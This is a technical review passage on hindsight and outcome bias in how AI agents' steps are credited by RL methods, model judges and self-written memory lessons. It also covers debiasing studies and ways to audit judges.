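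They calculate that if B succeeds with probability p and A with probability q, and the group contains m calls to A and one to B, B wrongly comes out ahead with probability p × (1 − qᵐ). For the two tools in the export example and seven calls to A, this is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9⁷) = 31%. Situations with such uneven evidence also rise from 9% to 28% during training, because the agent settles on one action and tries others only occasionally.

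This error is mostly noise that averages out, although Li and colleagues call it a bias. Their formula for its size counts only the cases where B succeeds. B gets a large penalty when it fails, and with these success rates it averages about −0.70 across both cases. Training on many groups would therefore still teach the agent to prefer A, but individual updates can push it the wrong way.

ECPO changes the step credit in two ways. It first gives all calls to the same action in the same situation a shared score, and moves that score towards the situation's average when there are few calls. The shrunken average for an action with n calls is

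(n × the action's average result + 2 × the situation's average result) / (n + 2)

A single call to B therefore keeps a third of its distance from the average. ECPO then multiplies the step credit by a weight that is lower when results vary more between calls to the same action.

Applying the published formulas to Li and colleagues' own example gives a surprising result. After the shrinkage, ECPO divides the scores by the standard deviation between the actions, which makes them large again. The weight should then be only 0.02, because almost all of the variation is luck. But the experiments set a minimum weight of 0.5 in situations that pass some basic checks, one of which is that the agent is at least seven steps into the run. With simple results of 1 and 0, the step credits are:

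| Call | GiGPO | ECPO with the minimum weight | ECPO without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeds | +0.38 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| A, fails | −2.65 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| B, succeeds | +0.38 | +0.67 | +0.03 |

With the settings from the experiments, ECPO gives the lucky call to B more step credit than GiGPO does. Li and colleagues prove that ECPO reduces this credit, but their proof assumes that the scale stays the same.

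ECPO helps the unlucky call to A. GiGPO gives it a penalty of 2.65 for failing, while ECPO gives it the same score as every other call to A. The GRPO signal still penalizes the call for the failure, but the step credit no longer adds a second penalty. Sharing scores this way may explain some of ECPO's benefit.

With the 1.5B model, ECPO had a success rate of 92.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.5% for GiGPO, and 71.9% on WebShop, compared with 64.6%. With the 7B model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. On ALFWorld, the 1.5B model reached 89.8% with only the shared and shrunken scores, 89.6% with only the weights, and 92.7% with both. Rewards also varied less late in training. The WebShop gain is harder to explain, because runs there can be as short as six or seven steps, and ECPO gives no step credit before the seventh.

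Collecting more attempts per task also helps. GiGPO improved from 71.9% with four attempts to 87.5% with eight and 90.6% with ten. ECPO still added 4 to 5 points at each number of attempts.

### Written verdicts from a model judge

A judge's verdict is easier to inspect than a likelihood. In *CriticSearch*, Zhang and colleagues rescale the judge's Good and Bad labels into an advantage for each turn, so any effect of hindsight on a label carries over into training.

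*HindSearch* (2026) trains an agent on advice as well as an evaluation. After a failed run, a judge reads everything the agent did and the correct answer, then writes what the agent should have done differently. Training converts this advice into a signal for every token. The advice contains much more information than a failing grade, but it can assume knowledge the agent didn't have. For example, if the answer is an obscure architect, the judge may recommend searching for the architect by name.

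The judge in *DRACO* (2026) receives a list of criteria that the run passed or failed and names the steps responsible for each result. Its instructions require it to name at least one step for every pass or fail, even when the agent's mistake was to leave something out. If one criterion is that the export succeeded and the call to A fails by chance, the judge still has to name a step, most likely that call.

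Two other methods make more allowance for bad luck. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a judge scores how useful each search was and whether the reasoning was correct, but these scores redistribute credit only within successful runs. The stated reason is that a search can fail because the document collection lacks the answer or the search engine misses it. The judge therefore can't single out a sensible search for blame in a failed run, although the failure still lowers the whole run's score. The judge agreed with human annotators on 95% of 97 search rounds. If the annotators also knew how the runs ended, they could share a hindsight bias with the judge, and the agreement rate would not reveal it.

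*StraTA* (2026) has the agent work from an explicit strategy, then review its own run and flag steps that neither helped the run succeed nor followed the strategy. Each flag subtracts a fixed amount from the step's reward. An unlucky call to A would not be penalized if the strategy included calling the more reliable tool. This protection depends on the strategy being good and on the agent judging itself fairly.

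### Checking a step by removing it

In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test by experiment whether a step was needed, instead of relying on a judge's opinion. They take a successful run, remove one step and any later steps that depended on it, and replay the rest. If the run still succeeds, they label the removed step redundant. They then train a language model on these labels to recognise redundant steps in new runs. Necessary steps get a bonus, and successful runs lose reward in proportion to their share of redundant steps.

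These labels are much better evidence of what a step contributed than a model's impression. But a step that contributed nothing may still have been a good decision. Suppose the agent looks for a potato in one cabinet, then finds it in the next. Removing the first visit doesn't prevent success, so the label is "redundant", even if the agent had no way of knowing which cabinet to try first. Wen and colleagues exempt steps that only gather information, such as examining an object, but not steps that also change the situation, such as walking to a cabinet or opening it.

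TrajEvolve also deletes redundant steps and trains the agent on the shortened run. In the example, the agent would learn from a run in which it walks straight to the right cabinet for no apparent reason. Across many rooms, this may teach the agent where potatoes usually are, but it could also teach it to guess when it should search.

The cabinet example shows that luck remains even in a predictable environment. All eight attempts start in the same room with the potato in the same place, so methods that compare them will favour whichever cabinet happened to contain it. Most of this bias should average out over many different rooms.

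### What better success rates can show

HCAPO, GraphHCA, RELACE and ECPO all improve on GRPO in their own experiments, so their step signals are useful for training on these tasks when used as part of the full methods. The methods are harder to compare with each other because the baselines differ so much between papers. The table shows success rates for the 1.5B model on ALFWorld and WebShop.

| Source of the figures | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
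|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 72.8% / 56.8% | 86.7% / 65.0% | 87.0% / 68.5% |
| GraphHCA | 71.1% / 64.1% | 89.5% / 74.2% | 95.7% / 81.3% |
| RELACE | 77.9% / 71.4% | 90.9% / 73.8% | 96.4% / 79.4% |
| ECPO | 72.8% / 52.6% | 87.5% / 64.6% | 92.7% / 71.9% |

GRPO's result on WebShop ranges from 52.6% to 71.4%, and this 18.8-point difference is larger than any new method's gain over GiGPO. Some papers copy baseline results from earlier work instead of running the methods again. HCAPO scores 3.5 points above GiGPO on WebShop in the HCAPO paper, but the same HCAPO score is 5.7 points below GiGPO's in the GraphHCA paper.

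A higher success rate also doesn't prove that the individual credits are correct. The gain may come from a stronger preference for short runs, less noisy updates, or the removal of penalties in successful runs. ECPO raises the success rate even though its formulas give extra credit to the lucky action it was designed to correct. A method could also assign credit accurately but improve the success rate only a little if GRPO already averages out most of the errors.

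None of the four papers adds random tool failures to the environment or tests whether a sound step keeps its credit after failing by chance. Li and colleagues come closest because they study lucky actions directly. They measure how often the evidence is uneven and what results training produces, but they don't test whether the credit matches each action's true success rate.

ALFWorld would make that comparison fairly easy. Researchers could make one tool fail in 10% of calls and another in 40%, restart the agent many times from just before it chooses a tool, and measure the true advantage of each choice. They could then check the average credit each method assigns, and separately check the credit it assigns to failed calls to the better tool.

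## Lessons that agents write after lucky and unlucky runs

A verdict on a run can also change an agent's behaviour without training, if the agent writes a lesson after the run and reads it before a later one. After one unlucky failure of tool A, for example, the agent can write a rule against calling A.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory of this kind. After each task, a language model reads the run and labels it a success or a failure, without access to the correct answer. The agent's model then writes up to three short pieces of advice, which the system adds to its memory without deleting anything. Before a new task, the system finds the most similar past task and gives the agent the advice from that run. On one set of online shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 49.7% of the time with advice from one past run, 44.4% with advice from four and 39.0% without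 a memory.

Lessons from failures can be useful, since success on the same tasks was only 46.5% when the agent learned from successes alone. But the instruction for failures is written as if the agent could have prevented them. The model has to work out why the run failed and write down strategies for avoiding the failure in future. After an unlucky call to A, the right conclusion is that nothing needs to change, but the instruction doesn't include that option.

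### An experiment with results assigned by chance

Nakayashiki used ReasoningBank's instructions to test the effects of lessons written after runs whose results came down to luck. For each of the 256 tasks with a choice of two tools, a script produced four versions of a previous run. The agent called either the better or the worse tool, and the call either worked or hit a temporary error. Eleven models each wrote a lesson from every version.

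A fresh session of the same model then chose the first tool for the next run. It saw both tools' records, the previous result and one of four notes: the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the task, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the design and analysis plan before collecting the data. The 90,084 valid answers include those for two modified writing instructions. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

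| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant note | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, worked | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Better tool, failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Worse tool, worked | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

When the better tool failed by chance, the lesson the agent wrote about it raised the share of wrong choices from 0.4% to 11.6%. Sessions in the same row had the same records and previous result, so only the lesson can explain the difference. Nakayashiki's main measure also subtracts the small difference the lesson made after a success, which leaves an effect of 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6).

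The lesson had this effect only when it came with a reported failure. When the previous run had succeeded, models given the lesson from the failed version chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show whether models followed the advice or counted one failure twice, once from the report and once from the lesson. A note that repeated the failure without giving advice would separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

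In the two-tool example, where B is 30 points less reliable, choosing B 11.6% of the time would lower the next run's chance of success by about 3.5 points. Averaged over all runs, the loss would be only about 0.35 points, because A fails one time in ten. These figures are based on an average over 11 models, and some of the models show much larger effects.

### Why only part of the effect is a clear error

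In half of the tasks, the record stated that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events, so switching to the worse tool was clearly a mistake. The effect was 4.2 points in these tasks and 18.1 points in the other half, where the record gave only the counts. So only about a fifth of the total effect comes from tasks in which switching was clearly wrong.

Without that sentence, a recent failure might mean that the tool is temporarily broken. In the earlier outage example, A was still the better choice after one failure if the chance of an outage was 1%. A model that counted the same failure twice would estimate only a 45% chance that A's next call works and would switch to B. If the model is told that failures are independent, counting one twice barely changes its estimate, which could explain why the effect was much smaller in those tasks.

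But one failure alone didn't seem to be enough to make the models switch. With an irrelevant note, ten of the eleven never chose the worse tool after the better one failed, whether or not the record mentioned independence. The lesson added no new observation, because it came from the run they had just read about. The prompt didn't disclose this, though. It described the notes only as coming from earlier runs of the task, so the models may reasonably have treated the advice as based on more experience than one failure.

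The comparison between the two halves has limits too. The halves contain different tasks. The lesson writers also saw the sentence about independence, so it may have improved the lessons, the later choices, or both.

### Why lucky successes had little effect

After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The effect was 0.2 points (interval −0.1 to 0.5). DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

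The tools' records, which show that the worse tool is worse, are one reason for the difference, but they can't fully explain it because they were also available after the unlucky failures. Nakayashiki suggests that the failure instruction encourages a change by presupposing a fault. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave its reason when it chose the better tool but not when it chose the worse one.

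Some evidence from a related task supports the explanation based on the instruction. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), a language model read an agent's runs and proposed changes to the agent's prompts and safety checks. The runs contained no violations, so the right proposal was to change nothing. In single proposals, the model invented failures only when three conditions held together: the instruction presupposed failures, the runs contained a pattern that looked like a rule, and the set of rules was open-ended.

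### Differences between models and two changes to the instruction

Nakayashiki tested two changes to the writing instructions. The first adds three sentences that ask the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, remind it that one result isn't enough to tell, and allow a different recommendation only if the decision was unsound. The second replaces the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single neutral one, and invites the writer to say if nothing needs to change.

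The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Original instruction | Three added sentences | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
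| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so a model could have a low rate because it wrote better lessons or because it read bad ones more critically. Mentioning the worse tool doesn't make a lesson harmful. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its lessons from these failures and never chose it. In one lesson it wrote that "one failure is expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in its lessons but still chose it in 10.5% of cases. In one lesson it called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break", although the record in that task covered 180 runs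 of each tool and included a statement that failures were independent.

Other lessons contained reasonable advice that the next session misapplied. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. In the two-tool example, an agent that can't retry A would raise its chance of success from 90% to 96% by calling B after A fails. But the next Qwen session used the advice to choose its first tool in a new run. Nakayashiki selected the published examples of harmful lessons from cases where the model had switched, so they don't show how common this mistake is.

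A test with planted instructions might also miss the problem. Kimi K3 obeyed the bare instruction to use the worse tool in 0 of 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 in 4 of 1,024, but the lessons they wrote themselves misled both models.

The three added sentences reliably reduced the effect in Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The single instruction reliably reduced it in five of the six most affected models. Neither method worked for the sixth, Mistral Large 4. With the added sentences, Mistral still wrote in one task that a database timeout is a signal to switch tools, and in its next session it cited this lesson when it picked the worse tool. The single instruction both uses neutral wording and explicitly gives the option to change nothing, so the study can't show which of the two helped more.

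No failure in the experiment meant that a tool had changed, so a writer that ignored every failure would have got a perfect score. Nobody knows whether the new instructions would also stop agents from noticing a broken tool. In general, knowing the results does help lesson writers. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote lessons over eight series of 20 tasks for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. Its average score was 84.4 when it learned how each attempt had ended and 77.8 when it didn't.

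The exact wording of the original instruction may also matter. The instruction in ReasoningBank's released code includes the request for "recovery procedures", but the version printed in the paper does not. Nakayashiki changed a rule in the released version so that writers could name the tools, and tested neither the printed version nor the unmodified code.

### Luck and checking errors in agents' memories

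Agents with full memories have stored similar mistakes. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini on web-browsing tasks and read some of the lessons it wrote. In one task, the agent had to find how much a customer had spent at a shop on a certain day. It correctly answered $0.00, but the automatic checker marked this wrong because it required "0". The agent then wrote a lesson about looking for purchases under other accounts or through guest checkout, although only the format of its answer had caused the failure.

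The agent also saved an unreliable shortcut to its memory after a success. It had to check whether a university was within an hour's drive of an airport, but the map website didn't show a route. It calculated the straight-line distance from the coordinates, multiplied it by 1.3, and estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes. The checker only required the word "yes", so the agent passed and saved the method as a "robust" fallback. The estimate was good enough for that question, but the method works poorly for questions that ask for an exact distance. The agent retrieved it repeatedly in later map tasks, and more often in the runs where it had saved the method earlier.

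This case suggests that Nakayashiki's result for lucky successes may not extend to agents that lack a record of how well each method works. But it is only an example, and it has no comparison run in which the same shortcut failed.

If chance events enter an agent's memory and spread, identical experiments should produce more varied results with a memory than without. With GPT-5-mini, results varied more with a memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, compared with about 12 expected if memory made no difference. On the map tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 2.8 points without a memory to 8.3 with one. But in tests of ReasoningBank with two other models, variation increased in only 12 of 24 comparisons, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds generally.

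Ye and colleagues gave their agent the benchmark's grade for each run. An agent in ordinary use often has to grade itself, which adds another source of error. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without a reference answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. If an agent's memory relies on these grades, wrong answers will be stored as good examples. Even so, on a benchmark of database queries, an agent with a self-graded memory was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% without the memory.

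Ouyang and colleagues also found that the share of wrong labels used to build the memory had little effect on the agent's success rate when they simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% (their actual judge's accuracy was 72.7%). But they tested this on only one set of shopping tasks. When Ye and colleagues ran ReasoningBank six times on those tasks with a different model, the best and worst runs differed by 8 points, so the earlier test could easily have missed a moderate effect of wrong labels.

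### What happens after the first lesson

Nakayashiki's models read one lesson and made one choice, and they could see both tools' records. Under these conditions, the error might correct itself. If the agent calls A again and it works, the old lesson has almost no effect on the next choice. An agent that lacks the records, or retrieves the lesson months later, may not correct the error so easily.

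Bad luck can also do more lasting damage than good luck once an agent acts on its lessons. An agent that stops calling A after an unlucky failure gets no new results from A that could show the lesson was wrong. If it keeps calling B after a lucky success, it will see B fail in four runs out of ten, which gives it a chance to correct the lesson.

Trying a lesson on the task it came from doesn't solve this. In the two-tool example, a lesson to call B instead of A would pass that test 60% of the time. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared several rules for saving lessons and found that requiring improvement on the original task wasn't enough to keep a memory reliable as lessons accumulated.

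Deleting a bad lesson may not remove the error either, because an agent that follows a mistaken rule can write new rules based on the resulting runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe this cycle in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their alternative stores the runs and results and writes new guidance for each task. It had a higher overall success rate than the other memory designs they tested. An agent choosing between A and B could then see an unlucky failure of A alongside the roughly nine successes that usually accompany it.

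## Ways to keep the result out of the judgement

An agent that stores the results of many runs can see that one failure of A was unusual. A judge with a single run can't, so developers need another way to keep the failure from lowering the rating of a good choice. The simplest is to tell the judge to disregard the result. Hiding the result or collecting more results takes more work but relies less on the judge's ability to disregard a result it knows.

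### Instructions for people

Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which clinicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which one was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. These clinicians showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some.

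Explaining how things could have gone otherwise, which psychologists call considering the opposite, makes it harder to settle on one causal explanation. Roese and Vohs advise against asking for more than two or three alternatives. If people struggle to think of more, they may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

Roese and Vohs call considering alternatives consistently effective, but in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. These were comparisons between different studies, though, and researchers may have tried remedies mostly where the bias was strong. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports that considering alternatives made no difference in a 1997 experiment with state judges, while Roese and Vohs cite the same experiment as support for the method.

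Instructions to jurors have mostly failed. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood study, some jurors were also told to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. According to the online essay *Hindsight bias*, 56% of them called the city negligent, compared with 57% of the jurors who didn't get the instruction.

The reason given for an instruction may matter. Clarkson and colleagues (2002), in *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, asked people to judge an auditor accused of negligence. A plain warning about the effect of knowing the outcome helped only a little. Instructions worked significantly better when they stressed that using the outcome is wrong or that the evaluation is serious. This fits the replication of the heart case, where most people saw nothing wrong with using the result, so a warning about an unconscious error would give them little reason to change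 their rating.

Conklin suspected that the instructions in previous studies came too late, after jurors had already read about the injury. He recruited 132 people online and gave each a short legal case, such as a prank that injured an elderly person. Half first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened. On average, they estimated the likelihood of injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for the rest.

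This experiment can't show that the warning removed the bias, because nobody estimated the risk without knowing about the injury. If people who didn't know about it would have said 50%, the warning made readers overcorrect. Readers could also tell from the warning which way they were likely to err, so some may simply have lowered their answers. Since nobody received the same warning after reading the case, the experiment doesn't test whether the warning's timing matters.

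### Advice from a language model

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a study by the Behavioural Insights Team, tested whether a language model can reduce outcome bias in people. In the study, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport. A very accurate app reported that 11% of drivers arrived late on an industrial route and 15% on an express route. In the scenario, they took the industrial route. Half read that the passenger caught the flight, and half read that the taxi got stuck behind a truck and the passenger missed it. Everyone then chose a route for the next trip.

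The share choosing the worse route was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight among people without a language model, and 10 points higher among people who saw advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. The gap was about 26 points when people could click for advice but didn't have to, and about 25 when the model asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers. Neither of these gaps differed reliably from the 32-point gap without a model.

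The advice may have worked by getting people to compare 11% with 15%, not by getting them to ignore the missed flight. If BIT's slides are right, advice cut the share choosing the worse route from about 65% to 31% after a missed flight, and from about 33% to 20% after a smooth trip, so it also helped people who had no missed flight to ignore. BIT's regression table seems to swap the labels of the two results. BIT included the result of the trip in the model's prompt.

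The result is less certain because many people dropped out. Of those without the model, 94% finished the study, compared with 70% of those who had to see advice. BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts, several of its findings, including the one on outcome bias, could shrink substantially or even reverse. The benefit also may not last. When BIT later gave people new questions about two other biases without the model, those who had used it earlier did no better.

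### Instructions in a judge's prompt

Instructions have worked better with language models, at least in narrow tests. When told to set the result aside, most models in Jhang's experiment gave estimates within a few points of those they gave without knowing the result. In another study, a neutral writing instruction removed most of the harm from lessons about unlucky failures. Neither study had a model rate the steps of an agent's run.

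*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses such an instruction in a method for finding the decisive step of a failed run. Software first traces which steps fed into the final result by following requests between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that reappear later. The judge receives detailed records of those steps and a brief overview of the whole run. It must assess each action by what the agent was asked to do and "the information available at that step". If it finds a mistake, it then uses later steps to decide whether that mistake caused the failure.

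Separating the two questions is sensible because the first is about decision quality, and only the second, about contribution, needs the rest of the run. But the judge answers both in one call, with the outcome in the prompt. On the Who&When benchmark, the prompt also includes the correct answer to the task. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, it includes the agents' own claim about how the task ended.

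CoLFA found the exact step in 44.6% of the Who&When runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge, and in 46.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash. When Luo and colleagues gave the judge the complete original record, accuracy fell to 37.0% with DeepSeek and 39.1% with GLM, so selecting and organising the steps helps.

The experiment doesn't show whether the instruction helps, because every version used the same prompt. Removing the instruction would test its effect on accuracy but not on outcome bias, because all of these runs failed and the judge never sees the same decision with a good result.

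### Asking a model to ignore something, or hiding it

A developer who doesn't trust an instruction to ignore the result can leave the result out of the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared these two approaches for information about race and gender. They asked Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They also gave each decision to a fresh copy of the model without the person's race or gender, and measured how far the two answers differed.

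The table shows the average distance in log-odds. An increase of one unit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

| What the informed model was told | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| To say what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| To consider only a redacted copy, shown later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

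Every instruction moved the informed model's answers further from the blind copy's, including the one that asked directly for the blind answer. But giving the informed model the blind copy's actual "yes" or "no" brought its answers closer to the blind ones than they were with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

The instructions partly reduced the average bias for or against particular groups. A model can treat groups more equally on average while its individual answers become less like the ones it would give without the information. Anyone who trains an agent on individual scores would need to check both the average bias and the individual answers.

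Log-odds can also make a change look more important than it is. A move from 99% to 99.99% is 4.6 units, but the answer is "yes" either way. Some of the extra distance may also come from the wording of the instructions, which could change an answer even if the model had nothing to ignore.

These results seem to conflict with Jhang's, but Jhang used newer models, asked for percentages, and told the models to ignore an outcome, whereas Christian and Mazor didn't test outcomes. Their study is a good reason not to assume that an instruction works, but it doesn't show how well a current judge would ignore a failed export.

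In a second experiment, the models judged 60 disputes between the user and another person, and could overrule a copy of themselves that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy favoured the user, and 76% when it didn't. A judge that knows an export failed could overrule a blind rating just as selectively, so a developer who wants a blind rating should use it without letting that judge change it.

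### Judging each step before its result

An outcome-blind judge of agent runs needs a transcript that stops right after the agent's action. The judge should see all earlier results, because the agent saw them, but not the response to the action it is rating. Many logs don't separate an action from its response. CoLFA, for example, stores a tool's output in the same step as the call, so a judge that reads one step at a time would see the tool's error message together with the call.

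Software, rather than a language model, should remove the result from what the judge reads. When Christian and Mazor let models write the redacted prompts, GPT-4.1 left in gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the instruction. A summary by a model that knows the run failed could reveal the failure just as easily.

The choice of runs can also reveal the result. If developers send only failed runs for review, a judge can guess the result from the task description. Courts have the same problem with split trials, in which jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the injury. Conklin reports mixed evidence on whether these trials reduce hindsight bias, and notes that jurors can assume somebody was hurt because there is a trial. Developers can avoid this problem by mixing successful and failed runs and using the same prompt for both.

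Step-by-step reading on Who&When is close to blind judging, except that the judge knows the run failed. Luo and colleagues repeated it with newer models, and the table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Method | Exact step, Who&When | Right agent, Who&When | Tokens per run, Who&When | Exact step, LongRCA | Tokens per run, LongRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.4% | 60.3% | 8,400 | 1.4% | 52,800 |
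| One step at a time | 28.8% | 45.1% | 111,100 | 7.6% | 950,000 |
| CoLFA | 44.6% | 64.7% | 6,900 | 21.8% | 22,400 |

Judges found the exact step more often when they read the log one step at a time than when they read it whole, so a judge can do better without seeing later steps. But reading step by step used 13 to 18 times as many tokens, because the judge rereads the earlier steps each time. Storing the processed text between calls would avoid much of this repeated processing.

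CoLFA did better still, and its judge has access to the later steps. Those steps are good evidence for its task, which is to find the mistake that caused the failure. A judge assessing only whether calling A was sensible doesn't need them, so CoLFA's result isn't an argument against judging decisions blind.

### What a blind judge misses

Some errors are hard to spot without the result. Suppose an agent has to book a train for 3 April and types 03/04. The website puts the month first, so the agent gets a ticket for 4 March. A judge that stops reading before the confirmation may see nothing wrong with the entry.

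If the page showed the required format, the agent was careless and the blind judge missed it. Otherwise the entry was reasonable, but the agent can still learn something useful about the site from the wrong ticket. Hiding the result would lose information in both cases. The lesson-writing study with GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this, since scores were higher when the model knew how each attempt had ended.

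A developer could keep the blind rating and add a second judge that is given the result. This judge could lower the rating only by quoting something the agent had seen before it acted. It could quote a label reading "MM/DD", for example, but not an error message that arrived after the action. Software can check that the quoted text appears before the action.

This rule wouldn't remove hindsight bias completely, because a judge told that the export failed could still quote the slow page as a clear warning. The developer should record how often the second call changes a rating after successes and after failures. If the judge reports overlooked warnings mainly in failed runs, even when the odds were known and the choice was right, the second call is reintroducing the bias.

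### Rerunning from the same state

Repeating a call several times from the same state and counting the successes reduces the influence of luck without hiding anything. If the true success rate is p, the rate measured over n independent reruns typically differs from it by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error.

| Reruns of each tool | Standard error for A (true rate 0.9) | Standard error for B (true rate 0.6) | Standard error of the difference |
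|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

If each tool were rerun five times, A would come out ahead 79% of the time, the two would tie 16% of the time, and B would come out ahead 6%. With 20 reruns of each, A's true lead of 0.3 is a little over twice the standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many reruns.

Doing this for every step takes a lot of compute. In a 60-step run, 20 reruns from each step make 1,200 continuations, which average about half the length of the full run, so together they take about as much compute as 600 full runs. A developer could instead rerun only the steps that a judge has criticised, plus a random sample of the others to help find some of the steps it wrongly approved.

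The formula also assumes that each rerun is independent of the others. If A is down for the afternoon, all 20 reruns that afternoon will fail, and the developer will learn no more about how often A goes down than from one rerun. Spreading the reruns over several days would give a fairer estimate.

Rerunning the step doesn't remove every kind of luck. Every rerun in which the agent types 03/04 will buy the wrong ticket, because the website's date format doesn't change. A success rate of 0 out of 20 correctly describes what the action does on that site, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have known the format. To rate the decision, the developer would have to try the same action on a range of sites that look alike to the agent but use different formats.

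Reruns can also test whether a judge blamed the right step. The developer corrects the step, lets the agent continue, and checks whether the run now succeeds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't done this test for CoLFA. The test needs a comparison group of reruns without the correction, because an unlucky run may succeed the second time anyway. For example, if a judge blames the call to A and the developer replaces it with B, 60% of the reruns will succeed, which may look like confirmation unless the developer also knows that calling A again would have succeeded 90% of the time.

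### Auditing a hindsight judge

Developers can check a judge before they train on its verdicts. The first check is an outcome-swap test on decisions of known quality, such as the calls to A and B, with a third version that gives no result. The judge should rate each version in a separate model call so that it can't copy an earlier answer.

Suppose a judge gives these average ratings out of 100 (the figures are invented):

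| Decision | No result | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to A | 80 | 82 | 55 |
| Call to B | 30 | 34 | 28 |

Bad luck lowers the good decision's score by 25 points, while good luck raises the poor decision's score by only 4. The developer should report these two numbers separately. Across both tools, successes score 16.5 points higher than failures on average, but that figure alone doesn't show that the problem is almost entirely with unlucky failures. The doctors who reviewed the abdominal pain case and the models that wrote lessons showed a similar imbalance.

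This judge still rates an unlucky call to A above a lucky call to B, so it ranks the tools correctly on average. But like any judge that penalises losses too heavily, it might discourage an agent from taking worthwhile risks.

The audit also needs complete runs without mistakes, half of which succeed and half of which fail by chance. The judge needs the option to answer that no step was at fault. If it blames a step in 10% of the clean successes and 45% of the clean failures, the result accounts for the 35-point difference. The 10% is how often it faults good work even without a bad result. The audit needs runs with a known error too, because a judge that never blames anything would pass every other check. Each of these runs should have a clean original for comparison, as in *trajectory-judge*.

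A few cases should contain an informative result, such as A's failure in the earlier example with a 5% chance of an outage. The audit should ask separately how good the choice was and what the agent should do next, because a judge that ignores every result would get the first question right and the second wrong.

The number of test cases determines how small a bias the audit can detect. With 100 clean failures and a true blame rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The cases should be different tasks, because repeating one task 100 times mainly shows how the judge handles that task. The developer should also run the audit with the same prompt, answer format and software as in training. If any of these change, the developer should repeat the audit, because such changes affected the judgments in Jhang's and Mohammadi's tests.
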